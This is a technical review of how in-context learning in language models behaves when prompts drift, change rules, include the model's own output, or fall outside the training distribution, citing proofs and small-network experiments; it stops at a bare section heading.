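# In-context learning when the prompt changes: drifting data, dialogue and unfamiliar inputs

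## What in-context learning assumes about a prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve at a task from information in its prompt, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay as they are. Someone who wants French words can type a few English words with their French equivalents, add one more English word and leave the gap for the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this kind, which, slightly tidied, runs:

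*sea → mer, oyster → huître, window → fenêtre, cheese →*

A good model continues with *fromage*. This version of the prompt doesn't mention French or translation, so only the pairs show what the task is. The term "in-context learning" goes back to *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, could translate, answer questions and fill in blanks from examples typed as plain text. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* quotes the paper's original definition, which covers both adapting to a task and merely recognising one. The difference hardly matters for French, but it matters a good deal for a task that wasn't in the training data.

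Most mathematical theory of in-context learning assumes that the whole prompt comes from a single, unchanging source of the kind that produced the training data. Many real prompts don't meet this assumption. A chat can change subject, a user can introduce private notation, and after an hour the model may have written most of the text.

### From tokens to a prediction

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design that most language models now use. The paper's English–French translation system had a list of 32,000 tokens.

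A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The step that lets one position draw on another is attention. Each position gets three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies the query at the current position with the key at every position it may use, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

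attention = softmax(query · keys / √d) × values,

where d is the length of the key vectors. At the last arrow in the cheese prompt, large weights on the earlier French words would bring in what the model needs to continue the pattern. A mask removes all later positions, so a prediction depends only on what came before. After the final layer another softmax assigns a probability to every token in the list. To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, which means that the model's output becomes its input.

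A language model is trained to predict the next token. Its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of these losses. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, consider the loss at each position separately and define in-context learning as a fall in that loss as the context grows. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had used the term in the same sense in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. This definition covers more than learning from worked examples. A model that predicts chapter ten of a novel better because chapter one introduced the characters is also learning in context. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) is broader still and counts any learned use of earlier observations to support later predictions,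 from simple memory upwards.

### One source for the whole prompt

For proofs, researchers need something cleaner than French vocabulary. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) defines a prompt as a sequence

(x₁, h(x₁), x₂, h(x₂), …, x_N, h(x_N), x_query),

with one unknown function h that links every input to its output. The model has to predict h(x_query). Usually h is linear: the output is a weighted sum of the entries of x, and the weights form a vector w. Different prompts have different vectors, but within a prompt w never moves. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, identify this fixed w as the common assumption of the earlier studies, and Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, make the same observation about nearly all theory in the field.

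The general notion behind it is a stationary source, a random process in which the probability of any given run of symbols is the same wherever the run starts. For example, a source is stationary if someone draws a coin at random from a bag of differently biased coins and flips it for the whole sequence. Context still helps here, because the model can use early flips to infer which coin was drawn. If there were only one coin and the model had already learned its bias in training, context would not help and the loss would stay flat.

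Riechers and colleagues point out that for a stationary source, the lowest achievable average loss cannot rise as the context grows. Because the statistics do not depend on position, predicting the tenth token from the eight tokens before it is exactly as hard, on average, as predicting the ninth from the eight before it. The tenth token has one more predecessor, which an ideal predictor can ignore, so it is no harder to predict on average than the ninth. If the source is not stationary, this argument fails because the first two predictions may not be equally hard.

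### Three departures

A prompt no longer fits this setting if the source of its pairs changes within the prompt. Suppose the translation prompt continues with *bread → pan, milk → leche* and then asks for *cheese* again. The right answer is now *queso*, and the French pairs are misleading. Dudley and colleagues study an abrupt change, in which one vector w applies to the pairs up to a change point and another applies to the rest. Qin and colleagues study drift, in which w changes slightly at every pair.

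A prompt can also be out of distribution, or unlike the training data, even when its source stays constant. If the English words are obscure terms from medieval law and the answers are still correct French, only the inputs are new. This is called covariate shift, which *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) distinguishes from its own subject, tasks outside the range that training covered. If someone shuffles the dictionary, so that *sea* always goes to *fenêtre* and *window* to *mer*, the rule itself is new, even though the words are ordinary. This is called concept shift. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) adds another kind of shift, a change in the amount of noise in the answers.

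The remaining, less obvious departure is that the prompt may contain the model's own earlier output. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told the location, correctly learns that a prize follows whichever box the expert opens. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability ½. If it picks box 1, it then treats this choice as if the expert had made it and predicts the prize with probability 1, although the correct probability is still ½. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, an event that reveals nothing about the hidden location, and to learn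 only from what happens next.

The same error can happen in translation. If the prompt is only *cheese →*, the target language is unspecified, and a model might sample *queso*. If it then treats *queso* like an example from the user, it will raise the probability of Spanish for the next word without any evidence that the user wants Spanish. Three French pairs in the prompt mostly remove this risk, because they already establish the language and the model's own *fromage* adds nothing false. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that the error can occur only when the observations have not yet revealed something hidden.

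None of these departures implies another. The best demonstration of a changing source with familiar prompts is *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* by Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), who trained transformers and other networks on sequences of 256 coin flips in which the coin's bias jumped at hidden positions. The test sequences came from the same generator, so the networks had seen such jumps in training. The best-trained transformers came very close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, the one with the lowest expected loss for sequences of that kind. In the shuffled dictionary, the prompt is unfamiliar but the rule is constant. In the box problem, the prize never moves and records that begin with "box 1" are as common in the training data as those that begin with "box 2", so the error comes entirely from who made the choice.

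A prompt can have a changing source and also be unfamiliar. Dudley and colleagues trained on prompts of 30 pairs with a change somewhere between pairs 10 and 20. A change after pair 12 is typical of that training, but a change after pair 25 would make the prompt unfamiliar as well. Length alone can also make a prompt unfamiliar. When Genewein and colleagues ran their networks on sequences of up to 4,096 flips, performance fell below the optimum but did not collapse.

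Genewein and colleagues note that documents often switch topic without warning. A language model's training may therefore have covered changes of topic like those in a prompt, but one has to check whether a particular model's training covered a particular kind of change.

### A changing rule inside a stationary process

A source can be stationary even if the rule generating its data changes. Suppose a coin's bias wanders between 0.3 and 0.7, turning back at the limits. For any one path of the bias, flip 5 and flip 500 can have different odds. Averaged over all possible paths, the two flips have the same odds, provided that the wandering follows the same law throughout and the starting bias is drawn from its long-run distribution. The moving bias is then part of a larger stationary process.

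Qin and colleagues' model of drift makes the condition exact. Each step sets

wᵢ = ρ wᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ,

where the persistence ρ (they write γ) is a number up to 1 and eᵢ is fresh random noise. The multiplication shrinks the variance of each entry of w by a factor ρ². If the variance of the noise is 1 − ρ² times that of w, the noise restores exactly what the shrinkage removed, and the average squared size of w stays constant. With ρ = 0.9 and a variance of 1, the noise needs a variance of 0.19. Rules ten steps apart then have a correlation of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, so old pairs lose most of their value while the process as a whole never changes. Set ρ to 1 and keep the noise, and the spread of w grows without end: that source really is non-stationary. Qin and colleagues mention the balancing condition in a footnote and do not impose it, so their analysis covers both cases.

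In the training prompts of Dudley and colleagues, pairs 1 and 2 always share a rule, but pairs 15 and 16 sometimes do not. The process is non-stationary because its statistics depend on position. It is still familiar to the model, which trained on it, so stationarity and familiarity are separate properties.

The earlier result about average loss still applies to the wandering coin, so more context cannot make the ideal predictor worse on average. But even with more context, it may not match a predictor that knows the current bias, because earlier flips become less informative as the bias changes.

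### Three meanings of "holding"

Asking whether in-context learning "holds" when a prompt changes combines three separate questions: whether the error rises, whether the prediction is the best available, and whether the model recovers.

Dudley and colleagues averaged the error over 5,000 test prompts in which the rule changed after pair 12. The error jumped in every version of the model, even one that was given the exact change point in advance. This jump was unavoidable because the model had seen no data from the new rule and, in the basic version of the task, the old rule carries no information about the new one. A version given only the range of possible change points still stayed close to Bayesian model averaging, which makes a prediction for each candidate change point and weights it by the candidate's probability given the data. This method is optimal under squared error when only the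 range is known. All the versions then improved, but those without the exact change point took longer. They had also done worse before the change, because their predictions had to account for the possibility that the rule had already changed.

Coin flips show how far predictions can diverge depending on whether a predictor discards old data. Genewein and colleagues use a standard estimator that puts the probability of heads at (heads + ½) / (flips + 1). Suppose a coin lands heads 20 times, giving an estimate of 0.976, and is then replaced by one that always lands tails. A predictor that keeps all its counts still puts heads at 0.5 after 20 tails in a row, while one that resets its counts at the swap is down to 0.083 after five. Both recover eventually, but only the one that resets is close to the best possible. If the second coin is fair instead, the loss rises to one bit per flip and stays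 there, even for a predictor given the coin's exact probabilities. Fair flips are unpredictable, so this lasting rise in loss isn't a sign that the predictor has failed.

Error can rise early in a prompt even when the source of the data does not change. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from several biased coins and found that the loss on a fair coin first went up. With three coins, of bias ¼, ½ and ¾, seeing one flip land heads moves the best estimate of the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.583 and raises the expected loss on the fair coin from 1 bit to about 1.02. The loss falls only after more flips. The result for stationary sources still holds, because it concerns the average over all the coins.

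Raw error alone is therefore a poor measure of a model. Genewein and colleagues measure regret, the excess loss over a predictor given the true bias at each moment. Even the Bayes-optimal predictor has some regret, because it has to infer each jump from the data, so a model is fairly judged by whether its regret matches that predictor's.

### What would count as evidence

The open question is how much of in-context learning remains, in each of these senses, when all three departures occur together in ordinary use of a language model. Several kinds of research are relevant, and they are not interchangeable.

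Proofs give certainty about simplified models. Qin and colleagues analyse a single layer of simplified attention, whereas in-context learning first appeared in language models at around 100 billion parameters, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate Bayesian model averaging arbitrarily closely, but this does not guarantee that training will find such a transformer. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers*, study what a fixed model does as it generates text indefinitely with no user input. Convergence in that limit does not establish how the model will behave after forty turns of conversation.

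Experiments with small trained networks can address all three meanings because the experimenter designed the data source and can compute the best prediction. Nobody can do this for real text, which Genewein and colleagues name as the main obstacle to extending their work beyond coin flips. Tests of language models in dialogue, which became prominent in 2025, can therefore show that errors rise and whether models recover, but they can't compare the models with an optimal predictor.

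Claims about the large systems therefore have to be inferred from the small ones. Genewein and colleagues suggest that few-shot learning and prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks a model, may both come from inferring changes in local statistics. Their evidence comes from coin flips, and they call the extension to richer data speculative. Riechers and colleagues derive in-context learning from next-token training only for prompts that resemble the training data, and leave other prompts as an open question.

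## From 2021: theories for prompts from one unchanging source

One of the earliest theories of in-context learning starts from a puzzle about format. A language model trains on ordinary documents, yet people often prompt it with a string of unrelated examples. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give GPT-3 as their case, with a prompt of three lines:

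*Albert Einstein was German*

*Mahatma Gandhi was Indian*

*Marie Curie was*

GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to *Polish*. In encyclopedia biographies, a nationality is usually followed by an occupation, as in "German physicist", and hardly ever by another person's name. Each line of the prompt is ordinary, but the transition from one line to the next is unlikely in the training data.

### A hidden concept behind each document

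Xie and colleagues treat a document as the output of a two-stage process. The process first picks one concept for the whole document, such as "encyclopedia biography". The concept then sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among unobserved states and emits a token at each step. Each next state depends only on the current one. The same words can continue differently under different concepts, so predicting the next token well means inferring the concept from the text so far.

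A prompt in this setting has n examples of k tokens each, a delimiter such as a line break between them, and an unfinished example at the end. All the examples share one concept, θ*. A model that matches the training distribution exactly predicts by Bayesian model averaging over concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | prompt, θ) × p(θ | prompt), summed over all concepts θ.

As examples accumulate, p(θ | prompt) concentrates on θ*, and the prediction approaches what it would be if the concept were known in advance. On this account, the prompt selects a concept that the model learned in training.

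Standard theorems about such concentration don't apply here, because they assume that observations are independent or come from the distribution that the model describes. Xie and colleagues instead compare the evidence in the examples with the misleading evidence that the junctions can contribute. They measure each example's evidence for θ* over a rival concept by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two concepts give to the data. The misleading evidence from a junction has a fixed bound. If the evidence for θ* exceeds this bound for every rival, the model's top answer converges to the best possible answer as n grows.

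Suppose that each example is 8 times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and that a junction can favour the rival by at most a factor of 3. The odds of the right concept then grow by a factor of at least 8/3 per example, and five examples bring them to about 135 to 1. If each example favoured the right concept by a factor of only 2, the theorem would give no guarantee. Longer examples help because they provide more evidence while the effect of a junction stays the same. Some rivals may be too similar to θ* to rule out, but they also give similar answers, and under further conditions the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/k.

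The theorem assumes that the training data contained the shared concept and that the delimiter isn't much more typical of one concept than of another. It also assumes that, under θ*, any hidden state can follow any other, so that even an odd junction has some probability.

The assumption that a model exactly matches the training distribution is demanding, because a rare context contributes almost nothing to the training loss. If a context has a probability of one in a billion and the model's loss there is 10 bits above the minimum, the average loss at that position rises by a hundred-millionth of a bit. Few-shot prompts are rare contexts of this kind, so a nearly perfect training loss is weak evidence of how well a model handles them. Only experiments can show whether real networks behave like the ideal one.

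### What the small networks did

For these experiments Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, with five concepts. They trained transformers on it, and also LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Both became more accurate as the number of examples rose to 64 and as the examples grew from 3 tokens to 10. In-context learning depended on the structure of the training data. It failed when a transformer was trained on a single concept or on random transitions, even though the random data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

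A few results support the worry about rare contexts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the 16-layer transformer had a slightly better loss on held-out documents than the LSTM, 1.33 against 1.35. But on prompts with 64 examples, the LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy and the transformer 84.7%, so two networks can fit the documents about equally well and still differ on prompts. Xie and colleagues also suggest that larger transformers learn better in context at the same training loss. The evidence for this is weaker, because the error margins of the 12-layer and 16-layer models overlap, and with a vocabulary of 150 tokens the larger model was no better.

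In some versions of GINC, accuracy was lower with a few examples in the prompt than with none, and it recovered only as more were added. The authors guess that the unfamiliar layout lowers accuracy at first, which would fit the idea that each junction between examples makes prediction harder. Reordering the same four examples also changed a 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10–40%.

Later work replaced the limit of infinitely many examples with bounds for short prompts. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the error into two parts: the distance between the trained model and the ideal predictor, and the uncertainty about the task that remains even with the ideal predictor. If training covered several types of task, uncertainty about which type applies shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Their theory also bounds the extra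 error when the inputs shift, a case where transformers trained on linear regression had already shown weaknesses.

Wakayama and Suzuki assume that the examples in a prompt are independent once the task is given. Their ideal predictor can therefore ignore the order of the examples, and they study a transformer whose attention gives every example the same weight. They note that if the examples depend on each other, their order could be informative and the transformer could need to weight them unequally. A prompt whose rule changes partway is such a case, because the most recent examples best reflect the current rule.

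### One loss term for each position

Riechers and colleagues reach in-context learning by another route, which doesn't need hidden concepts at all. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log p(x₁, …, x_L) = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}).

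The total loss, averaged over the training sequences, is C₁ + C₂ + … + C_L, where Cₙ is the model's average loss at position n. The lowest average loss that any predictor could have at that position is Hₙ, the entropy of the nth token given the earlier ones. This is the uncertainty about the token that remains for someone who knows the source perfectly. The difference Cₙ − Hₙ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives the true probabilities in every context that can occur.

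A predictor with the true probabilities reaches all the floors at once, so a model that minimizes the total loss also minimizes each term. The source doesn't have to be stationary. There is still a floor at every position when someone swaps a coin halfway through a sequence of flips, or when a conversation changes subject.

How the floors move with n depends only on the source. For a stationary source they can't rise, as the earlier comparison of the ninth and tenth tokens showed. *Entropy Rates and Asymptotic Equipartition*, a chapter of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, puts the same argument in general form:

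1. Hₙ₊₁ = H(Xₙ₊₁ | X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(Xₙ₊₁ | X₂, …, Xₙ), because dropping X₁ can't help.
2. H(Xₙ₊₁ | X₂, …, Xₙ) = H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) = Hₙ, by stationarity.

Step 1 holds for any source, and only step 2 needs stationarity.

The result applies to the floors, not to a trained network's loss. That loss can rise even on a stationary source if the gap between Cₙ and Hₙ widens with n, as it may beyond the lengths covered in training. The floors can also stay level, as they do for a single coin of known bias.

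### A perfect predictor whose loss rises

Suppose every training sequence consists of 50 heads followed by 50 flips of a fair coin. An ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 1 at positions 1 to 50, so its loss there is 0. From position 51 on, it gives heads and tails ½ each and loses 1 bit per flip. No predictor can have a lower average loss at any position. Yet its loss rises with more context, so if in-context learning is defined as a falling loss, this predictor does the opposite.

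The proof fails at step 2, as expected. At n = 50, the inequality in step 1 holds because H(X₅₁ | X₁, …, X₅₀) and H(X₅₁ | X₂, …, X₅₀) are both 1 bit. Step 2 requires H(X₅₀ | X₁, …, X₄₉) to be 1 bit as well, but it is 0.

Reversing the sequence leads to the opposite error. If the 50 fair flips come before the 50 heads, the optimal loss drops from 1 bit to 0 at position 51. A predictor can achieve that drop by counting positions, without using the results of the flips. So when a source isn't stationary, a rise or fall in loss doesn't show whether a model has used its context.

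This source becomes stationary if the 100-flip pattern repeats forever and each sequence starts at a random point in it. The first flip is now heads with probability ¾, which gives a floor of about 0.81 bits. With a long enough context, the predictor can infer its position in the pattern, and the floor approaches 0.5 bits, the average of the two halves. The loss still jumps within each sequence whenever a run of guaranteed heads ends, but the jumps fall at different positions in different sequences, so they don't show in the average. Likewise, a loss curve averaged over thousands of documents can fall smoothly even if the loss rises suddenly within each one.

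### Predicting the whole curve

For data from a known hidden Markov model, Riechers and colleagues can calculate the floor at every position exactly. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities after each token. The floor at a given position is the predictor's remaining uncertainty about the next token, averaged over all the sets of probabilities that the context could have led to.

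One of their sources, the Golden Mean process, never produces two 1s in a row. If it otherwise picks 0 or 1 with equal chance, a third of its tokens are 1s, and the floor for the first token is about 0.92 bits. After a 1 the next token is certain, and after a 0 it is a fair coin flip, so the floor is ⅔ of a bit from the second token on. In a variant whose next token depends on the five before it, the floor settles after five tokens. The Even process allows only even numbers of 1s between 0s. It has two hidden states, but after a long run of 1s it can be unclear whether the count so far is odd or even, so the floor keeps falling exponentially toward a limit it never reaches.

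Riechers and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of up to 100 tokens from these sources and averaged the loss at each position over 200,000 sequences. The measured curves moved towards the calculated ones during training. In the experiments with biased coins, the curves matched at the first few positions only when the network was given a special token to mark the start of the sequence. Without that token, even a five-layer model did not match the calculated loss at those positions.

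The match is strong evidence for the theory in this setting because the authors derived the curves from the data source alone and didn't fit them to the networks.

### Working out which source this is

Apart from the bag of coins, each source so far has produced sequences that all share the same long-run statistics. Real training data is closer to the bag. A document has one language and usually one author, so its statistics differ from those of the whole collection. Such a source is *non-ergodic*, meaning that it consists of several components and each sequence comes from one of them. The mixture as a whole can still be stationary, and then its floors can't rise as the context grows. Here they fall because the context gradually reveals which component the sequence came from.

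Riechers and colleagues illustrate this with two sources of filler text that differ only in a name, *Mr. Dursley* in one and *Mr. Wonka* in the other. Until a name appears, the two sources are indistinguishable. After one mention, the trained transformer predicts the right name with high confidence. Transformers often do such a task with an induction head, an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. They also trained a recurrent network, which has no attention and so can't form an induction head. It reached almost the same loss as the transformer at each position, which suggests that the drop in loss comes from the structure of the data and that an induction head is only one way to exploit that structure.

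A name identifies the component at once because each name belongs to only one. If the components share all their tokens and differ only in the probabilities, the evidence builds up gradually. For example, if two coins land heads with probability ¼ and ¾, every head multiplies the odds for the second coin by 3 and every tail divides them by 3, so three more heads than tails multiply the odds by 27. Xie and colleagues rely on the same accumulation of evidence, but their prompts also contain junctions.

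The excess loss, meaning the part due to not knowing the coin, falls at a rate that depends on the number of components. With a few coins, it eventually falls exponentially. With very many coins, whose biases fill the whole range from 0 to 1, coins with similar biases are almost indistinguishable, and the excess falls only as 1/(2n) nats, where n is the number of flips. The excess is therefore 0.01 nats after 50 flips and 0.005 after 100 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A model's loss on a given coin also depends on which other coins were in its training data, even when the prompt contains only flips of that coin.

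### Prompts from outside the mixture

All of this applies only to prompts that the training source could have produced. Riechers and colleagues point out that low training loss determines a network's behaviour only in contexts that can occur in the training data. On a new source, the network can at best reach the lowest loss that source allows, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it will come close. They expect architecture to matter in this case, even though it made little difference within the training distribution.

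*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes the same limit in Bayesian terms: a model can be very efficient on familiar families of tasks, but it inherits the assumptions of its training mixture. In an early example using GINC, in-context learning failed when Xie and colleagues drew prompts from five new concepts.

In-context learning can still work on unfamiliar sources if the training mixture is diverse enough. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on mixtures of between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains, each with ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. Models trained on few chains matched the context to the nearest chain from training and did badly on new ones. Among models given the same amount of training, the error on new chains dropped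 abruptly once the mixture had about 64 chains, and beyond that it was nearly as low as on familiar chains. The models trained on these larger mixtures estimated the transition probabilities from the context itself. GINC's five concepts may have been too few, although the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

Further training can undo this ability. With 128 chains, Park and colleagues saw the error on new chains fall and then climb again. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive when this happens for a simpler source, in which each document has one topic and every word in it is an independent draw from that topic's word probabilities. Two predictors are available:

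- The specialised predictor stores the D topics from training and works out which one the document has, which takes a number of words proportional to log D.
- The in-context predictor stores no topics. It estimates the probability of a word as (count + 1) / (t + K) after t words, where K is the size of the vocabulary, and it needs at least about K words before it is much use.

The in-context rule is simple, and the amount of training data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of topics, D. Specialisation begins when the number of training words is comparable to D × K, where K is the vocabulary size. This product is roughly the number of probabilities that describe the topics. With 512 topics, a 32-word vocabulary and 128-word documents, specialisation begins at about 128 documents. One-layer transformers matched both predictions. As the training data grew past this point, their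 loss on familiar topics fell further and their loss on new topics rose.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning of new topics must fade as the training data grows, unless the model is constrained, for example by a limited number of parameters or a limited training budget. For language models this is only a conjecture, since nobody can count the "topics" of the web, and a corpus with enough of them might never reach the point where the model specialises. The new topics in the experiments were also only mildly new, because they came from the same random procedure as the old ones, and every document kept a single topic throughout.

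### An exact solution for one layer of attention

A more recent theory gives up realism in exchange for exact formulas. An and Huang (2026), in *Exact theory of next-token prediction*, study one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. A sequence has N tokens, each a vector of D random numbers. The output at the last token, x_N, is

y = (1/N) Σ xₐ (xₐ · W x_N), summed over all N tokens xₐ,

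so each token enters the sum with a weight that depends on its match with W x_N. The matrix W is diagonal and contains D adjustable numbers. A "teacher" network of the same form has fixed random numbers on its diagonal, and a "student" has to recover them from P training sequences and the teacher's output at the last token of each.

For short contexts, the error depends mostly on how many equations the student has relative to the number of unknowns. A sequence of N tokens gives N independent equations about the D unknown numbers, so P sequences give PN equations. Without noise, the best achievable error falls linearly as P grows and reaches zero when PN = D. With 500 unknowns and 10 tokens per sequence, that takes 50 sequences. If the teacher's outputs are noisy and nothing limits the size of the student's weights, the error peaks sharply at the same point, because the student has just enough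 equations to fit the noise exactly. The error falls again with more data, a pattern statisticians call double descent. Simulations with 500-dimensional tokens agreed with the formulas.

In the infinite-context case, N grows in proportion to D as both go to infinity. The differences between training sets then average out, and the student's estimate without noise becomes

estimated weight = b / (b + r) × true weight,

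where b is the strength of the data in the training objective and r the strength of a penalty on large weights. All weights shrink by the same factor, whichever sequences the student happened to see. This is the shrinkage of ridge regression, a standard method that adds such a penalty to least squares. If b is three times r, every weight comes out at ¾ of its true value and the relative squared error is 1/16. For fixed b and r, the number of training sequences per token dimension drops out of the formula altogether. An and Huang attribute the improvement that their simulations still show to the finite size of the tokens.

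The set-up doesn't support reading "infinite context" as a result about very long prompts. The student reproduces a teacher's output and never predicts the next token in a text. The tokens are independent Gaussian vectors, so earlier ones carry no information about later ones. The teacher also keeps the same weights for every sequence, so the student learns the task during training and stores it in its weights, rather than inferring it from the context. Every token has the same distribution, at every position and in both training and test sequences, and no sequence includes the student's own output.

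## From 2023: prompts unlike the training data

Much of the research on unfamiliar prompts uses a test that Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022. They trained transformers from scratch on linear prompts like those described earlier, where each output is w · x and every prompt has a new vector w.

This test is useful because the right answer is known. Without noise, as many pairs as w has entries normally determine w. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method that minimizes the total squared error, then recovers it exactly, whatever range the inputs or w come from. Garg and colleagues found that trained transformers predict very much like least squares on familiar prompts. Several later papers concluded that a transformer runs a learning algorithm of this kind while it processes the prompt. Unfamiliar prompts can test this idea because least squares still works on them, while a network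 that has only learned to match its results on training prompts may fail.

### What one layer of attention learns

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* gives an exact answer for a single layer of linear attention. The paper proves that an idealised form of gradient training, from a suitable starting point, reaches the best weights such a layer can have. If the inputs are single numbers and the training prompts are long, the trained layer computes approximately

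prediction = x_query × (average of x × y in the prompt) / (average of x² in training).

Least squares uses the same formula, except that it divides by the average of x² in the prompt, whereas the layer divides by a value stored in its weights.

Suppose the true slope w is 3 and the training inputs have an average square of 1. In a prompt like the training data, the average of x × y is about 3, and dividing by 1 gives the right slope. If a test doubles all the inputs, that average rises to about 12. Least squares divides it by 4 and still gets 3, but the layer divides by 1 and gets 12. In general, scaling the inputs by c makes the layer's prediction c² times the correct value. More examples don't fix the error from this covariate shift, because they only bring the estimate closer to the same wrong value.

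The layer still predicts well under other changes. Its prediction is proportional to the outputs in the prompt, so w can be of any size. Noise in the outputs averages out over a long prompt. The query can come from a new distribution if the prompt has enough examples and their inputs resemble those in training. But short training prompts cause an error that adding examples to the test prompt doesn't remove. With N pairs per training prompt and one-dimensional inputs, the stored denominator is too large by a factor of 1 + 2/N. For N = 40, the layer underestimates every slope by about 5%.

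Varying the inputs during training doesn't solve the problem for this layer, because it can't divide by a quantity that it computes from the prompt. The paper tests this in theory by giving each training prompt its own input variance, drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The layer must still use the same denominator for every prompt, and the best choice is 3, because high-variance prompts produce the largest errors and dominate the training loss. A prompt whose inputs have a variance of 1 then gets a third of the right slope, and one with a variance of 6 gets twice the right slope, even though both come from the training mixture.

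### Deeper networks and shifted inputs

A full transformer doesn't have this limit. The same paper reports experiments with GPT-2-style networks on linear functions of 20 variables. A network trained with one fixed input variance still worked on random variances of the same average size, but it failed when those variances were multiplied by 4 or 9. Training with varied input variances helped at high variances, although at a factor of 9 the networks still did worse than least squares.

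The error also jumped when a test prompt was longer than any in training. The paper's conjecture is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for every position, and that the vectors for positions beyond the training length still have their random initial values.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, shifted the mean of the inputs instead of changing their scale. Their training inputs had ten entries, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the test inputs, a "mild" shift raised the mean of every entry to 2 and a "severe" one raised it to 4. Even the mild shift is large in ten dimensions, because a typical training input lies about 3.2 from the origin, while a typical test input under the mild shift lies about 7.1 from it.

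They compared transformers with a simpler network that encodes each pair separately, averages the codes and predicts from the average. This design suits the task because the order of the pairs doesn't matter, but the transformers did better on familiar prompts and lost accuracy more gradually under the mild shift. Under the severe shift, neither kind of network learned from the examples. A network's rank on familiar prompts did not predict its rank on shifted ones.

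Their theory helps to explain why. For noiseless data of this kind, least squares is the predictor with the lowest possible training loss. Gaussian inputs can take any value, so a network that matched least squares everywhere would also be right on the shifted prompts. But such prompts, like the few-shot prompts in Xie and colleagues' theory, are so rare in training that a network can have a low loss without matching least squares on them.

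### Polynomials without noise

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) is the most detailed study of these failures. The authors use noiseless polynomials of degree 1 to 6 in one variable. A polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, so polynomial regression can recover it from n + 1 input-output pairs and predict its value at any input. The authors distinguish in-distribution learning, which requires accuracy on functions and inputs like those in training, from distribution-independent learning, which requires accuracy on every function of the class, at every input, once the examples determine the function.

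Their transformers had 12 layers and trained on prompts of up to 41 pairs, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The main test kept the inputs in this range but drew the coefficients from −σ to σ, with σ up to 10. This is a concept shift because the prompt follows a rule from outside the training range. The examples and the query still share that rule. For straight lines, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 at σ = 1 to 0.04 at σ = 2, 0.62 at σ = 3 and 27 at σ = 10. Higher-degree polynomials gave similar results.

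Some of this growth is expected, since larger coefficients produce larger outputs. If a method's predictions are proportional to the outputs in the prompt, outputs ten times as large give a squared error 100 times as large. The error of kernel ridge regression, a standard way to fit smooth curves, grew by about that much, while the transformer's error grew by a factor of about three million.

Naim and colleagues call this a cliff, a term that fits the transformers' almost immediate loss of near-perfect accuracy better than the gradual decline that follows. Relative to the size of the outputs, the squared error was about 2% at σ = 2, 15% at σ = 3, 37% at σ = 5 and 65% at σ = 10. A network that always predicts 0 would have an error of 100%.

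Unfamiliar inputs caused failures too, even when they were no larger in magnitude than the training inputs. A network trained on inputs from 0 to 1 did badly on inputs from −1 to 0. With ten-dimensional inputs and random nonlinear functions, the relative error rose from 23% on familiar prompts to 77% on prompts with three times the input range.

Training on a wider range made the failure begin at a larger σ, but it also made the network less precise. A network trained with inputs and coefficients from −5 to 5 had an error on straight lines of at most 0.03 up to σ = 5. Its error at σ = 1 was 0.01, about a thousand times that of the original network. Beyond its training range, the error rose again, reaching 1.61 at σ = 10.

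### Two proposed causes

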